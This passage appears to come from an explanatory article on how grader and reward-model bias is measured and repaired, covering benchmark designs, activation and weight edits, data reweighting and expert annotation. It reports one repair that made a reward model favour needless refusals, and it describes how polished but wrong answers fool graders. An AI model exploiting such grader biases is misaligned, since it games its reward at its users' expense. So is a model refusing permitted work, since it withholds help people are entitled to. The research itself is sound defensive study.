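Researchers can also test a grader by giving it a plain, correct reply and a polished one that is wrong. The polished reply might divide the 15 accidents by twelve months, get 1.25 a month and congratulate the student on a sound argument. A good grader should prefer the plain reply about the roadworks.

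*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,327 tests of this kind, built from chat, code, maths and safety questions. Each test has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

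One reward model gave a correct description of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. In 2024, one of the best reward models chose correctly in only 46.6% of hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

The hard comparisons are a little unfair to graders. In the chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, so a grader has to weigh one mistake against ten times as much text. The short correct answer is still usually the better choice, but not every failure to choose it comes from a preference for formatting.

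Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, cover more kinds of bias. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs that people have already judged. For seven of its twelve biases, including length, confidence, flattery and attractive formatting, a model rewrites both answers so that the worse one has more of the feature. A stronger model then discards pairs in which the rewriting seems to have changed which answer is better. The researchers count only the judgements that a grader got right before the change:

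bias sensitivity = right judgements that became wrong / all originally right judgements

This distinguishes bias from ignorance. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't show that the judge favours a particular style.

Bias sensitivity ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy on the original pairs did not reliably predict sensitivity. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 were both about 83% accurate, but their sensitivities were 11.4% and 23.3%. Specific-looking figures and technical terms reversed 68.6% of Prometheus's correct judgements but only 1.7% of Claude's. Claude was more sensitive to formatting, which reversed 22.1% of its correct judgements.

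The lowest figures probably overstate bias. After the edits, Claude changed 384 right judgements to wrong ones and 291 wrong judgements to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. Some of those changes must reflect unstable verdicts or side effects of the rewriting. Prometheus had a much clearer bias, changing 1,251 right judgements to wrong ones and only 352 wrong judgements to right ones.

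Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, provide more recent scores. They tested five reward models before and after a repair that reduces the influence of features such as length and confidence:

| Test | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Arena comparisons where style conflicts with preference | 32.8% | 50.8% |

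Guessing would score 50% on all three, so even the repaired models did no better than chance on the Arena comparisons. These tests take few resources to run, but they can wrongly count a preference for a needed list as bias. If a rewrite removes the numbered steps from a correct set of instructions, a judge may have a good reason to prefer the other answer.

### Changing the reward model from inside

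A typical reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h, and multiplies them by a list of weights, w, to get a score. Liu, Miao and colleagues edit only these weights. They estimate a direction C in which the numbers change as an answer gets longer or more confident, then subtract part of the weights in that direction:

new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 2 and 1. If C is (0, 1), it isolates length perfectly, and an edit with λ = 1 leaves weights of 2 and 0. But correct answers are often longer, so the estimate of C might be (0.6, 0.8). The same edit then leaves weights of 0.8 and −0.6, so correctness counts for less than half as much and extra length lowers the score. Setting λ to 0.5 leaves more sensible weights of 1.4 and 0.2.

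Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reward models. They located a direction by subtracting the model's average activations for one kind of answer from those for another, such as direct answers from hedged ones, and then removed it at different strengths. One such repair was meant to make rewards for stated confidence better match correctness. In one reward model, the correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but fell to 0.01 at 1.5 times that strength. In another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength.

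Their repairs for length, hedging and the position of an answer barely affected general accuracy, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. Sycophancy was much harder to repair. They couldn't reduce a reward model's agreement with users who were wrong without making it less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other harm. Inside these models, agreement seems to be mixed up with information that the score depends on.

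In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identify neurons in a reward model whose activity varies with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks or bold text. They fix each of these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the model, at its median value whenever the model scores an answer.

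Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change the training data instead. They estimate how giving each preference pair more weight would affect results on RM-Bench, then train a new reward model with the pairs reweighted. These are the RM-Bench results for both methods, along with a repair by Huang and colleagues that subtracts an estimated length trend:

| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
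|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing neurons | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Subtracting the length trend | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Reweighting data, three targets | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Reweighting data, fifteen targets | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% |

The first two rows are for one reward model and the last two for another. If style had no influence on the score, the three columns would be about equal. A drop on the easy comparisons can therefore be a good sign, since some of those correct choices were based on style. Subtracting the length trend overcorrected, leaving a reward model that did much better when the right answer was the plainer one. Fixing neurons changed almost nothing here, though it raised a second reward model's score on the hard comparisons by about two points.

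The normal column shows how well a reward model recognises the right answer when style gives no help, and none of the repairs changed that score by more than two points. The repairs reduced the influence of style but did not make the models noticeably better at judging content.

The reweighting experiment also shows that optimizing for one test can lower accuracy on another. Wang, Donoway and Murfet set out to worsen results on the easy comparisons and improve them on the hard ones, and they did both. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen, even though the fifteen-target version had the better overall RM-Bench score. The method makes such side effects easier to investigate. The three-target version became much worse at preferring helpful answers to needless refusals, and the researchers traced most of this to a small class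 of training pairs.

Better scores matter mainly if they lead to better policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small models with one reward model, before and after its repair. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of their answers from 1 to 10:

| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Words per answer | 274 | 331 | 285 |
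| Qwen3-4B | Quality | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Words per answer | 301 | 318 | 291 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Quality | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

With the original reward model, Qwen's answers grew by a fifth while their quality hardly changed. Repairing the reward model prevented most of this growth without lowering the quality of either policy's answers, and sycophancy also fell. This is better evidence than a higher benchmark score, but the quality ratings come from another model. The main comparison also leaves out confidence, the marker that increased when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

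Editing weights or neurons takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it does require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. Reweighting takes more compute because it requires training again, although weights computed on one Gemma model also worked on a smaller and a larger one.

### Asking trained readers

When a task has no known right answer, researchers can ask skilled readers to mark a text's faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", a popular term for poor AI-generated writing. The researchers used the answers to define seven kinds of fault, including low information density, irrelevance and repetitive structure.

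Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled them. They had practised beforehand and discussed the labels in several rounds.

The editors agreed much more on where the problems were than on whether a text was slop. In news articles, 64–80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapped with another's. Agreement between pairs on the overall verdict was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, about what chance would produce. A text can have several weak sentences and still be worth reading, so two editors who notice the same faults may reasonably reach different verdicts.

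Agreement also varied by fault. On a measure designed for labels that are much rarer or more common than others, it was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.55 for density, but only 0.24 for relevance and 0.15 for structure. No fault scored above 0.18 on kappa, the more usual measure. The low figure for relevance is the most troubling, because judging whether a remark bears on the task is close to judging whether it contributes anything. Editors would probably all highlight "deserves closer scrutiny" in the echo reply, but they might disagree about whether the standard reply was irrelevant or just brief.

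Having readers mark faults is slow and expensive. Each reader took 10 to 15 minutes on a news article, which costs roughly $6 to $11 at $35–45 an hour. Models can't yet replace the readers, since Shaib and colleagues found that capable reasoning models couldn't reliably identify slop. Readers also mark faults in human writing, so a highlighted passage doesn't prove that a model wrote it.

Training on the overall verdicts would mostly teach a model one editor's taste. The highlighted passages would be a better training signal because editors agree on them more. But a model can simply leave out every highlighted phrase, and the echo reply without its last sentence would still contain nothing about the roadworks.
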